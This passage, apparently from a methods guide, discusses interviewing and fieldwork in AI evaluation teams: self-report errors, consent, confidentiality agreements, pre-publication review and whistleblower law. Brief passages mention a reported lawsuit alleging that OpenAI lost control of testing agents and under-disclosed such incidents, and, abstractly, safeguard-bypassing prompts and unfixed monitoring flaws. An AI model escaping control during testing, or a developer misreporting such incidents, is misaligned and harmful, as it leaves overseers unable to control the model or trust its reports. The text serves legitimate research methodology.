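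LaPiere's comparison is weaker than it looks, because the owner who answered the letter may not have been the clerk who met the couple, and the letter asked about Chinese people in general. An interview study of AI companies could easily make the same mistake. A head of safety may describe the company's policy on failed tests, while a junior evaluator decides whether a run counts as failed.

Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler defended interviewing in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014). They objected to what they called methodological tribalism, where researchers defend a favourite technique instead of asking what each is good for. In their view, interviews can show how people classify others, what they aspire to, and how they imagine situations they are not currently in. An observer may wait months to hear anyone say such things. Interviewers can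 also compare people in many places, while an observer mostly learns about the situations that arise at one site.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Lamont and Swidler do not claim that talk is a reliable record of behaviour, and Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can reveal how people make sense of their lives. They differ mainly over how much of sociology should study behaviour in particular situations. Much of what outsiders want to know about AI evaluation concerns behaviour, such as whether a team ran a test, who saw the score, and whether anything changed. On those questions, Jerolmack and Khan have the better argument. Lamont and Swidler's defence of interviews fits studies of how people understand a task, such as the interviews in which most red teamers described their work as a search for successful attacks.

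### When developers misjudged their own speed

The size of self-report errors is usually unknown because nobody has an independent measurement. METR made such a measurement in a 2025 randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

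Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR's confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the low end is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

This finding about speed is now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with later tools, and in February 2026 it estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the new figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back tasks for this reason. METR had to ask them to learn this, because the timings covered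 only the tasks they submitted.

The methodological lesson has lasted better. AI Engineer, a site for people who build software with AI, states it narrowly, as a difference between perceived speed and measured completion time. Interviewers should be careful not to apply it to all self-reports, because METR's completion times were themselves reported by the developers, who also recorded their screens. The developers could say how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which none of them had observed. Interviewees are therefore likely to be more reliable on "When did you finish the test?" than on "Did the test make the model safer?", because to answer the second question they have to imagine a model that nobody built.

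For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025), a study of its own staff, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, half from February 2025 and half from August. In the survey, staff said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive because of it. They said the figures were 28% and 20% a year earlier.

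The transcripts support part of this. Between February and August, the longest chains of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21 actions on average, and the number of human turns per conversation fell from 6.2 to 4.1, so staff were evidently handing over longer pieces of work. But the transcripts can't confirm the 50% figure, because they don't show how long the same work would have taken without Claude. The figure depends on the kind of judgement that the developers in METR's study had got wrong a few months earlier.

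Anthropic reported that it got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal Slack channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people directly, then interviewed the first 53 who agreed. People keen on the product were probably quicker to answer. The responses were not anonymous, and the company asking whether the product worked was both its seller and the respondents' employer. The interviews are more convincing on matters the company had less reason to advertise, such as engineers' worries that they were losing skills or asking their colleagues for help less often.

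### Evaluators

Evaluators know how they built a test, what broke, and how much time they had. Their knowledge of the model depends on their access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most third-party evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, and companies often update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to repeat the assessment. An outside evaluator may therefore describe the test accurately without knowing whether the company released the version they tested.

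*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 interviews from July and August 2025 with people who run human uplift studies, which are trials that compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. One expert on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model which used to run code and install tools was now refusing more requests, and inferred that the developer had updated it. An interviewer who wrote that "the developer changed the model during the study" would be reporting that inference as an observation. The developer's records could show whether it was correct.

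Interviews can cover work that never becomes public. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Published accounts can also lack detail. One expert complained that model cards, the documents that companies release with a model, often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week to complete the task.

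The same secrecy limits what evaluators can say. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed ten experts to design a standard form for describing how an evaluation was carried out. They promised not to share anything an interviewee said until that person had confirmed it in writing. Two of the ten spoke off the record, and the researchers could not confirm attributions in time, so they left both out of the analysis. The promise probably made the other eight more candid, but it also let them withdraw statements, and readers can't tell what, if anything, they withdrew.

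Under this study's interview guide, each interview lasted 30 minutes, with up to ten minutes for general questions and twelve for questions about the person's role. People who manage evaluations and explain them to policymakers had six role questions, or about two minutes for each. In two minutes, most people will state a general rule, which is the kind of interview answer that is least reliable as evidence of behaviour.

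Some of the questions avoid this by asking about particular cases. Staufer and colleagues asked report writers to describe two situations in which they had decided differently about what to publish, and managers to describe how they had chosen the auditors for a recent evaluation. A recent evaluation has a date and participants, so a researcher can look for a document or a second witness to check the answer.

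Another question asks managers how easily they could mislead people about evaluation results if they wanted to. The question is clever because managers can describe weaknesses in the system without confessing to anything. Their answers would be good evidence about opportunities to mislead but would not show that anyone had taken them. Staufer and colleagues do not report the answers in their summary of the interviews.

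Evaluators also have a stake in their answers. Like embedded assessors, those at third-party organisations depend on the developer for access. They may also benefit from saying that the industry needs more testing, longer deadlines and accredited auditors. Four of Staufer and colleagues' interviewees, three of them at third-party evaluators, said that people in their field would welcome standard timeframes. They may be right, and they are well placed to know how rushed the work is. But the case for standard timeframes would be stronger if a product manager who wanted to launch sooner had also supported them.

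Researchers in these studies mostly recruit participants through acquaintances. Staufer and colleagues approached people whose expertise they already knew of. Paskov and colleagues used snowball sampling, starting from published uplift studies. Both methods tend to miss evaluators who publish nothing, as does searching for red teamers through their public datasets. Both are also unlikely to find someone who left the field after a dispute.

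### Developers

A developer's staff can know things that no outside evaluator can, such as which results the company left out of a report and who made that decision. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares ten interviews from September 2025 with a much larger set of documents. It scores 186 reports that developers released with their models, from 0 for no mention of a social impact to 3 for a detailed evaluation. The impacts include bias, environmental effects and the working conditions of the people who label data.

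The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The two quarters contain only four and eleven models, from different mixes of companies, but the researchers also found declines when they compared successive releases from the same developer.

Interviewees gave possible reasons for the decline in reporting shown in the documents. One, at a for-profit developer, said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Another said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay." The same person said evaluations tend to be run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

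These remarks deserve some weight because they are unflattering to the speakers' own side. Historians and courts give weight to admissions for a similar reason: people rarely invent things that embarrass them. "We downplay" is the stronger evidence because it describes the speaker's own organisation. The statement about what "companies" want may be an inference about competitors, whose motives the speaker may know no better than an outsider does.

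Neither remark shows that a particular company dropped a particular result for the reason given. Perhaps the person who used to calculate emissions left and nobody took over, which would also fit the reports. An interviewer could test this by asking who prepared the figures for the last report that included them.

Developers' employees have the most to lose by talking. Confidentiality agreements may cover unreleased models, test results and even the existence of a project, and someone could lose their job over a recognisable quotation. Employees can also gain by giving the company's official account, since many own shares in the company or want outsiders to think well of their work. If three employees give an interviewer the same polished sentence, they may share a belief or may be repeating wording from the communications department.

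Few developers accept interview invitations. Paskov and colleagues recruited only one person from industry despite repeated attempts. Staufer and colleagues list one interviewee at a "scaling lab", meaning a frontier developer. That person suggested that reports leave out details about evaluators because of time pressure, or because their writers think the technical details show quality well enough. This explanation is plausible and charitable, but the sample included no other developer who could confirm or dispute it.

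For *Under the Radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts. Four of them worked at companies developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Elliot Jones, who co-wrote the report, told the Lawfare podcast that both companies and academics would "love regulators to tell them" which evaluations to run.

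This is good evidence of what people in the field said they wanted in 2024, before the main European rules for general-purpose models took effect, but weaker evidence that companies would have welcomed any particular rule. A company might ask for clear requirements because uncertainty costs it money, because it expects to pass the tests it has in mind, or because asking commits it to nothing while no regulator can respond. To separate these motives, an interviewer could name a specific, expensive test and ask whether the company would support making it compulsory.

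### Regulators and other officials

Officials know what they asked a developer for, what they received, and whether anyone in their office read it. They usually don't know how the developer produced it. An official who says that a company "took the result seriously" is probably repeating what the company said in a meeting.

The existing interviews reveal little about regulators, partly because they include almost none. *Evaluation Cards* describes an online tool that gathers evaluation results and flags missing information, and its researchers interviewed policy and technical staff about what such a tool should contain. They classed five interviewees as policy stakeholders: the three evaluators from public agencies (two of them at an agency the paper calls non-regulatory), a political assistant in Europe, and the head of policy at a non-profit. All five may use evaluations in their work,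 but the paper does not describe any of them as able to fine a developer or block a release.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues report that policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to read evaluation reports closely. They attribute this to two interviewees, a policy researcher at an unnamed organisation and a member of operations staff at a third-party evaluator. The study did interview a government policymaker who also writes about evaluations, but does not cite that person on this point. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it is mostly what other people think policymakers do. An evaluator whose report had no effect might also prefer to believe that nobody had read it properly.

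Officials face legal limits on what they can disclose about a company, and they have interests of their own. An official whose office commissions evaluations may say that they influence policy, because it would be awkward to admit that they don't. One who wants a larger budget may stress how little the office can see. A press office may also choose the spokesperson or insist on attending, and the interviewer then hears the agency's position instead of one official's experience.

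Comparing groups can still be useful when they discuss the same practice. In the *Evaluation Cards* interviews, nearly all the technical evaluators wanted published results to include the settings needed to rerun a test. The policy interviewees also cared about this, but all five raised the question of who had reported a result, and they wanted a plain statement of what it meant. The lab employee in *Audit Cards* thought that report writers may consider the technical details sufficient. An official and a report's writer could therefore both be honest when one calls the report unusable and the other calls it complete.

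The interviews identified what to count, and the public record shows that the technical evaluators' complaint reflects more than a few bad experiences. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the results in its collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 cases it examined where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outside parties supplied 16.6% of them on average.

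### Asking every group the same questions

The lab employee's answers can be compared only loosely with the officials', because different researchers asked them different questions. A Delphi survey is designed to allow a stricter comparison by having each member of a panel rate the same list of statements, see how the others rated them, and rate them again. The organisers usually decide in advance what level of agreement counts as consensus.

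An initiative called Evals-Consensus applied this method to evaluation practice in 2026. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preregistered protocol with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and invites readers to nominate themselves. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the initiative had issued its first guidance, along with a public statement signed by people and organisations around the world. The guidance recommends that evaluators adopt shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations.

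Letting people nominate themselves should bring in some people the organisers had never met. It also favours those who already think the field needs shared standards, since someone who considers the exercise pointless is unlikely to volunteer. Registering the protocol in advance prevents the organisers from quietly lowering the threshold for consensus after seeing the ratings.

A Delphi panel can reach consensus even when most members of one group disagree. For example, if 27 of 30 auditors and three of 10 developers agree that "Developers should publish every failed test," the panel has 75% agreement, which many Delphi studies would count as consensus, although the other seven developers disagree. Anyone who wants to know where laboratories, auditors and regulators differ therefore needs the ratings broken down by group, preferably from the first round, before panel members saw each other's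 answers. People may change their ratings in later rounds because a good argument persuaded them or because they were tired of being in the minority.

Broad wording can also hide disagreement. Almost anyone would agree that people should document evaluations well, but developers and auditors are more likely to disagree about whether documentation includes the contract between them.

### The same few experts

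The field is small enough that interviewers can exhaust the pool of experts. In later rounds of recruitment, interviewees kept naming experts whom Paskov and colleagues had already contacted, and the researchers took this as a sign that they were approaching the limit of the population they could reach. One interviewee remarked that the uplift world is "still kind of small."

That inference is reasonable for one network, but if university researchers mostly know each other, the names will start to repeat even when the interviewers haven't reached a separate group inside companies. Thirteen of the 16 experts worked at universities or independent research institutions, and 14 were based in the United States.

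The four recent studies list 48 interviewees: ten in *Audit Cards*, ten in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 12 in *Evaluation Cards* and 16 in the uplift study. Because the interviewees are anonymous, readers can't tell whether these are 48 different people. The research teams overlap, since Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, is an author of the first three. If one evaluator made the same complaint to three teams, a literature review could count it as three independent findings. Researchers could reduce this risk without naming anyone by asking interviewees which similar studies they had taken part in and publishing the total.

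The *Evaluation Cards* team also asked interviewees to judge the tool it had built. Their comments were largely positive, and one called it better than the other ways of reviewing results. The interview guide included questions about the least useful feature and anything unclear, but the team concedes that recruiting through networks may have missed critical views. Praise given to an acquaintance who has just demonstrated a new tool is weak evidence that a stranger would use it.

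The number of interviews can be uncertain. *Evaluation Cards* describes 12 interviews in its methods section and has 12 rows in its participant table, but its abstract and limitations section give the number as ten. Paskov and colleagues report that 16 of the 53 people they contacted took part, which is about 30%, but they give the rate as 32.08%, which would be 17 of 53. Neither slip changes a finding, but both matter for working out who declined.

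Interviewers often defend a small sample by saying that the last few interviews produced no new themes, a condition known as saturation. Paskov and colleagues say more cautiously that later interviews raised few new themes, consistent with saturation, and add that they did not test for it formally.

An interviewer who stops after four interviews in a row with nothing new will often stop too early. If 10% of experts would raise a certain problem when asked, the chance that four randomly chosen experts all fail to raise it is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. Over all 16 interviews, the chance of missing the problem is still about 19%, and for a problem that only 5% of experts would raise, it is 44%.

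Those figures assume random selection, and recruiting through acquaintances can make a study more likely to miss a problem. If only company staff know about a problem and half of them would mention it, a study with one company interviewee has a 50% chance of missing it, however many academics the researchers also interview. "No new themes" can also mean that the questions stayed the same, or that the people coding the transcripts fitted new remarks into old categories. It is best read as a finding about the people interviewed and the questions they were asked.

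### Did a test result delay the release?

Triangulation means checking a claim against different kinds of evidence, and it works best when the claim is specific. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. On 11 July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the launch planned for the following week would be delayed to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The company released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. Someone recounting this later could easily say that a test result had delayed the release.

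Altman's announcement supports only part of the claim. It gives a planned date and a reason for moving it, the need for more testing, but that need could arise without any worrying result. A fieldworker with access to the company could divide the claim into four parts and look for separate evidence of each.

| Part of the claim | Records to find | What to ask in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The company had a date and moved it | Dated versions of the launch plan | Which date were you working towards that week? |
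| The result came before the move | Test logs; the first message reporting the score | When did you hear about the result, and from whom? |
| The people who moved the date knew the result | Meeting notes; drafts of the risk summary | What did you have in front of you when you decided? |
| Without the result, the date would have held | The list of unfinished launch tasks; earlier delays | What else was not ready that day? |

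If the fieldworker shows people the documents first, their memories will tend to match the documents. It is better to ask an evaluator, a product manager and an engineer separately what they remember, then compare their accounts with the records and go back to each of them about the differences. Three people who repeat the explanation they read in Altman's announcement count as one source.

People outside the company can help establish the dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that third parties reviewed OpenAI's safety work for this release. A reviewer would not know what executives said to each other, but could produce the email that came with a draft and so show which results existed when it was sent.

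The last part of the claim is the hardest to establish because nobody saw what would have happened otherwise, which is also why METR's developers misjudged their speed. There are rival explanations. Altman had already postponed the model in June, citing an unexpected research advance. On the day of the July announcement, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, which could have given OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own, though the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The fieldworker would look for discussion of Kimi K2 in messages about the launch date, and for changes to OpenAI's model between July and August that were unrelated to safety.

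Interviewees may also disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose the evaluator says safety testing held up the launch, while the engineer says the download servers weren't ready. If the launch was planned for 15 July, the servers were ready on 1 August and the tests finished on 5 August, both problems were real, but testing accounts for only the last four days of the three-week delay. The fieldworker would still need to find out whether a result had prolonged the testing or the tests had simply taken that long to run.

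## Consent, confidentiality and publication in a regulated lab

A fieldworker who investigates why a launch was delayed will collect draft risk summaries, messages about the release date, and perhaps an engineer's account that contradicts a manager's. The company may own the documents, and the engineer could lose their job for giving that account. What the fieldworker can publish depends on what the company and the engineer agreed to, and increasingly on laws that regulate the company's testing.

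### A manager's permission and a colleague's consent

When a gatekeeper signs an access agreement, the company agrees to let the researcher in. Each person still decides whether to give informed consent to take part, after hearing what the researcher will write down, who will read it and what could go wrong. A team lead can let the researcher attend a meeting, but can't agree on an evaluator's behalf to have the evaluator's complaint about a broken grader quoted.

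A team lead's support for a study can make an evaluator's consent less reliable, because the evaluator may not want to seem unhelpful to the person who writes their performance review. For the same reason, European data protection authorities are wary of consent that employees give their employer. Fieldworkers can reduce the pressure by asking people one at a time and not telling the manager who refused. Fieldworkers who are interns on the team can do less, because anyone who refuses still has to work with them the next day.

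Consent also needs renewing during a study. The American Anthropological Association's ethics guidance treats it as a continuing process, because fieldwork rarely stays on its original subject. For example, a team might agree in June to a study of how evaluators share tools. If a test in August produces an alarming result and the fieldworker starts writing about how the team handled it, the fieldworker should ask again, because people who were happy to discuss tools may not want a record of what they said that week. The fieldworker should also ask again after gaining access to an old chat channel, because its members wrote their messages before they knew anyone would study them.

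Some people who decline to take part in the study will still attend meetings with those who agreed. The usual rule is to leave their words out of the notes, but other people's replies can reveal what they said. If the notes record someone saying "No, the grader is fine", people who were there will remember who had called it broken. When someone who declined takes part in a discussion, it is safer to record only the decision, and to leave the room for any items that person leads. If the lead who decides which results count declines, the fieldworker probably needs to find another team or another research question.

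The most cautious people are likely to decline to take part, so the notes may make a team look more agreeable than it is. The fieldworker should report how many people declined, unless the team is so small that the number would identify them.

### Interviews that became a paper afterwards

Between July and September 2026, an employee of a software company interviewed colleagues on eleven teams about how they used AI. The company had commissioned the study for its own purposes, and the interviews were part of the employee's job. The employee later turned them into an academic paper, *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026).

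The paper analyses 98 interviews, each lasting roughly 10 to 30 minutes. In 65 of them, Verì asked about the company's policy on AI and data. Forty-one people knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. Of the 36 who used AI most often, 31 were unaware of a policy or unclear about it, which most employees would hesitate to tell a stranger.

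Participants had been told only about the study's internal purposes. Verì decided to write for an academic audience after collecting the data, and the company then reviewed the anonymised findings and authorised their publication. The paper does not mention any further request for the participants' consent.

The company's authorisation covered its own interests, namely its commercial secrets and its claim to material that an employee had gathered on paid time. The company could not agree to a new audience on the participants' behalf. For example, staff may not want a finding that they don't know the rules to be published, even if the company is content to publish it.

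Anonymisation protected the participants more. Verì removed the names of people, products and the company, numbered the teams and paraphrased what people had said. Few outsiders could identify anyone from the result. Colleagues could do so more easily, and the paper acknowledges that some risk of identification remains in small teams. Its published counts show how this can happen. In the smallest team, one answer changes the percentage of frequent users by 50 points, so the team had two respondents. All the teams that answered the standard questionnaire scored between 20% and 71.4%, so exactly one of the two was a frequent user. If both know that nobody else on the team was interviewed, each can work out the other's answer.

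In this case the answer would reveal only how often a colleague uses AI, and ethics rules often allow researchers to reuse data that no longer identifies anyone. Verì also explains the history plainly, which many researchers might not have done. Even so, the paper appeared only weeks after the last interviews, when most of the 98 people presumably still worked there. Writing to them and removing anyone who objected would have taken little effort.

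The same sequence would do more damage on an evaluation team. An evaluator might tell a colleague who is improving the testing process that the team skipped a check, but refuse to tell the same colleague for a doctoral thesis. An intern who might publish should ask about internal and academic use separately, before the first interview, so that people can accept one and refuse the other.

### Anonymity in a small field

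Removing a name protects someone only if many other people fit the remaining description. If a developer employs 60 evaluators, a quotation from "an evaluator" could come from any of them. Adding that the person works on biological risk might narrow the group to perhaps eight people, and adding that they are a former academic might narrow it to three. If the researcher also mentions that the person joined after the spring release, only one person might fit.

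For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), from the University of Bath, interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, in settings that included police work, commercial firms and support for survivors. They identified participants by letters and kept employers, job titles, technologies and locations vague, explaining that the field is small and specialised.

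These precautions mattered because some participants were very frank. One, identified as E, said they would use personal data "regardless of any repercussions" where exploitation was occurring. That remark might concern an employer or a data protection authority.

Labelling participants by letter carries its own risk, because a reader can collect everything that one participant said across the paper. The account of K, for example, mentions an academic background, work on tools for police and border settings, and a model that few people adopted. A former collaborator might recognise K from these details, though a stranger would not. Do-Ngoc and Carmel could hardly have dropped the letters, because they argue that a person's professional history shapes which ethical problems they notice, and readers need to connect the history with the judgement. Recruitment adds to the risk, because five of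 the 14 participants were referred by other interviewees, who could guess that the people they recommended had taken part.

The sociologist Martin Tolich calls the protection of participants from one another "internal confidentiality". It is harder to provide when studying a single team than a whole field, because everyone who attended a meeting knows who objected. A fieldworker can omit the letter that stands for the speaker from a sensitive quotation, attribute a remark to "one of the team", delay publication until people have changed jobs, or show people the passages about them beforehand. Each of these measures has a drawback. Without the letter, for instance, readers can't tell whether three complaints came from three people or from one.

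### The personal risk of raising a problem

Anonymity matters most to people who have criticised their employer. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Like evaluators of frontier models, these ethics staff had to tell product teams about problems shortly before a launch.

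Colleagues were mostly friendly to ethics staff in principle, but product managers controlled the time and money, and companies rewarded employees for meeting launch dates and improving metrics such as user engagement. Harm that a team had avoided was hard to measure. Ethics staff had no formal power to stop a launch, so they had to rely on persuasion, and someone who persisted became personally associated with the delay.

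Ali and colleagues interviewed one person who called pressing loudly for more caution "a risky thing to do". Another, whom they call Dave, had started a company's AI ethics work and then left. Dave expected to be the first to notice if something went wrong around a launch, and therefore to have to become a whistleblower with "no protections in place". The researchers found that people from marginalised backgrounds felt these pressures especially strongly.

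The study shows what ethics staff feared, but it can't show how often companies punish people for raising problems. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Four of the 25 who took part refused to be recorded. The people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to describe them, or the most eager, so the direction of the selection bias is unclear.

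The finding about marginalised staff made it harder to keep participants anonymous. To support the finding, the paper gives some participants' race and gender alongside their pseudonyms, and it also mentions one woman's doctoral studies and the kind of companies she had worked for. Do-Ngoc and Carmel could leave out such details because their argument did not depend on them.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a former intern who had three managers in a three-month internship. A fieldworker in that position could lose the manager who approved the study before finishing the first set of interviews, so they would need that approval in writing.

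### What a confidentiality agreement covers

A researcher should read the confidentiality agreement before accepting the job, because the company has little reason to negotiate afterwards. New employees may sign the agreement on their first morning without reading it closely.

The definition of confidential information in a confidentiality agreement determines how much the other clauses matter. A broad definition covers everything the company has not made public, including an argument at lunch about whether a test was fair. A researcher can ask for a narrower one that lists technical and commercial secrets and leaves out how people organise their work. The agreement should also name the outsiders the researcher may discuss the material with, such as a thesis supervisor, the university's ethics board and a lawyer. Otherwise a student could breach the contract by asking for advice.

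Ownership of field notes is easy to overlook, but the agreement should say that they belong to the researcher or the university. Under American copyright law, an employer generally owns what employees write as part of their jobs, and employment contracts often claim more. Such a clause could well cover notes that a researcher working as an intern types on a company laptop during a team meeting. If the company owns the notes, it can probably read them and learn which evaluator called the launch date reckless, which would break the researcher's promise of confidentiality. If security staff won't let notes leave the building, the researcher can keep two sets, with technical details only in the one that stays.

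A publication clause usually gives the company the right to see a manuscript before it is published. The clause should set a deadline for the company's response, because otherwise the company could block the paper by never replying.

How long a confidentiality agreement lasts can matter more than what it covers. Some agreements expire after a few years, while others last as long as the information stays secret. Non-disparagement clauses go further and forbid criticism, even when it rests entirely on public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. No ethnographer could work honestly under such a clause, because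 publishing any unflattering finding would breach it. The clause may appear in a severance or equity document instead of the confidentiality agreement, so a researcher has to read those too.

The last part of the agreement lists legal exceptions. American federal law, for example, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An intern can use such exceptions to talk to an investigator, but not to publish a chapter.

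Legal exceptions can also override the researcher's promises to participants. In 1993 Rik Scarce, a doctoral student in sociology, spent 159 days in jail for contempt because he refused to answer a grand jury's questions about confidential conversations with animal rights activists. The federal appeals court that covers California had upheld the contempt order. A consent form should therefore promise to keep identities confidential "as far as the law allows", and explain what that means.

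### A check for secrets or a veto over findings

A company has good reasons to read a manuscript before publication. An evaluator's notes might include a prompt that gets past a model's biological safeguards, or a monitoring flaw that engineers have not yet fixed. A review limited to such material is a secrets check, but it becomes a veto if the reviewer can also stop publication because the paper makes the company look careless.

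Suppose a draft reads, "The team dropped the second round of testing after the model answered the following question about a toxin," and then quotes the question. The reviewer can fairly remove the question, because it could help someone make the toxin. But the sentence before it contains no dangerous detail, so if the reviewer removes that too, the company has suppressed a finding.

Some cases are harder because the finding is itself the confidential information. If a paper reports that a company does not monitor certain agents, an attacker could use it to choose a target. Security researchers handle this by reporting the flaw privately and publishing after an agreed period, and an ethnographer could do the same. The agreement needs a fixed publication date, or the company could delay publication indefinitely by not repairing the flaw.

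The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) offers a useful model for redaction. It requires frontier developers to publish certain safety documents and lets them redact material on limited grounds, including trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full version for five years. The rule covers the developer's own documents, but a researcher could ask for the same terms in a contract. An outside reviewer acceptable to both sides could settle disputes.

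The startup checked Jarvers's manuscript for commercial secrets. The authorisation that Verì describes is closer to a veto, since a company that can authorise publication can presumably also refuse it. The company may not have changed anything, but readers can't tell what would have happened if the findings had been worse.

### What regulation changes

A regulated lab is an AI developer with legal duties concerning testing, documentation, reporting or risk management. The EU AI Act has imposed such duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

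The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in one of the Act's main lists. The delay gives companies like Jarvers's startup more time to prepare, but it did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

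The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a risk framework and reporting each model's risks and evaluations to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

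SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When developers with annual revenue above $500 million release such a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the extent of any third-party evaluation. The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

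Ethnographers routinely compare what a team did with what it later reported. Under these duties, that comparison might uncover a violation of the law, which gives the company's lawyers a new reason to keep the fieldworker out. The lawyers may also worry about legal privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of court, because an outsider's presence can destroy it. A visitor is therefore likely to miss meetings about whether a result has to be reported, though an intern on the payroll has a slightly better chance of attending.

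Field notes could also become evidence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap might partly reflect different definitions of an incident, so notes on how staff decided what to count would interest lawyers on both sides. The state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. It sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a researcher's notes may matter in court even where no AI statute is involved.

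### Whether an intern has protection

Whistleblower laws prohibit retaliation, such as dismissal, against people who report wrongdoing. They differ in whom they cover and can easily exclude an intern.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is the most generous, expressly covering paid and unpaid trainees, volunteers and people who work for contractors. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports about breaches of the AI Act (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A trainee who reasonably believes that a developer misreported a required test can report it inside the company or to the authorities. The European Commission's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Going to the press is riskier, because the Directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances,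 such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the Directive protects people from retaliation only if their contract is governed by EU law. A student from Paris on a Californian contract would probably have to rely on Californian law. The authorities also have three months to give feedback on a report, or up to six in exceptional cases, and many internships would be over by then.

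Under the code of practice, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. An intern at a company that has signed the code could cite this, but a voluntary code gives the intern a much weaker claim than a statute.

SB 53 is narrower because its strongest protections apply to a "covered employee", which the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An intern who runs biological-risk tests might qualify, although the definition doesn't specify whether running tests under supervision makes someone "responsible" for assessing the risk. An intern hired to study how the team communicates probably does not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower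 Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the broader standard for federal government employees, who can report a "substantial and specific" danger that falls short of a catastrophe. Their criticism is reasonable for reports of dangers, but the Californian law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53's rules, and those reports need not meet the catastrophic-risk threshold. Under the next section, as published on FindLaw, protected reports may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but journalists and universities are not listed.

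An intern outside this definition can still rely on California's general whistleblower rule, which SB 53 leaves in place. According to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), the rule covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of state or federal law. Most paid interns are employees, but a visiting ethnographer on a university stipend probably isn't.

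| Rule | Does it cover an intern? | What the intern may report |
|---|---|---|
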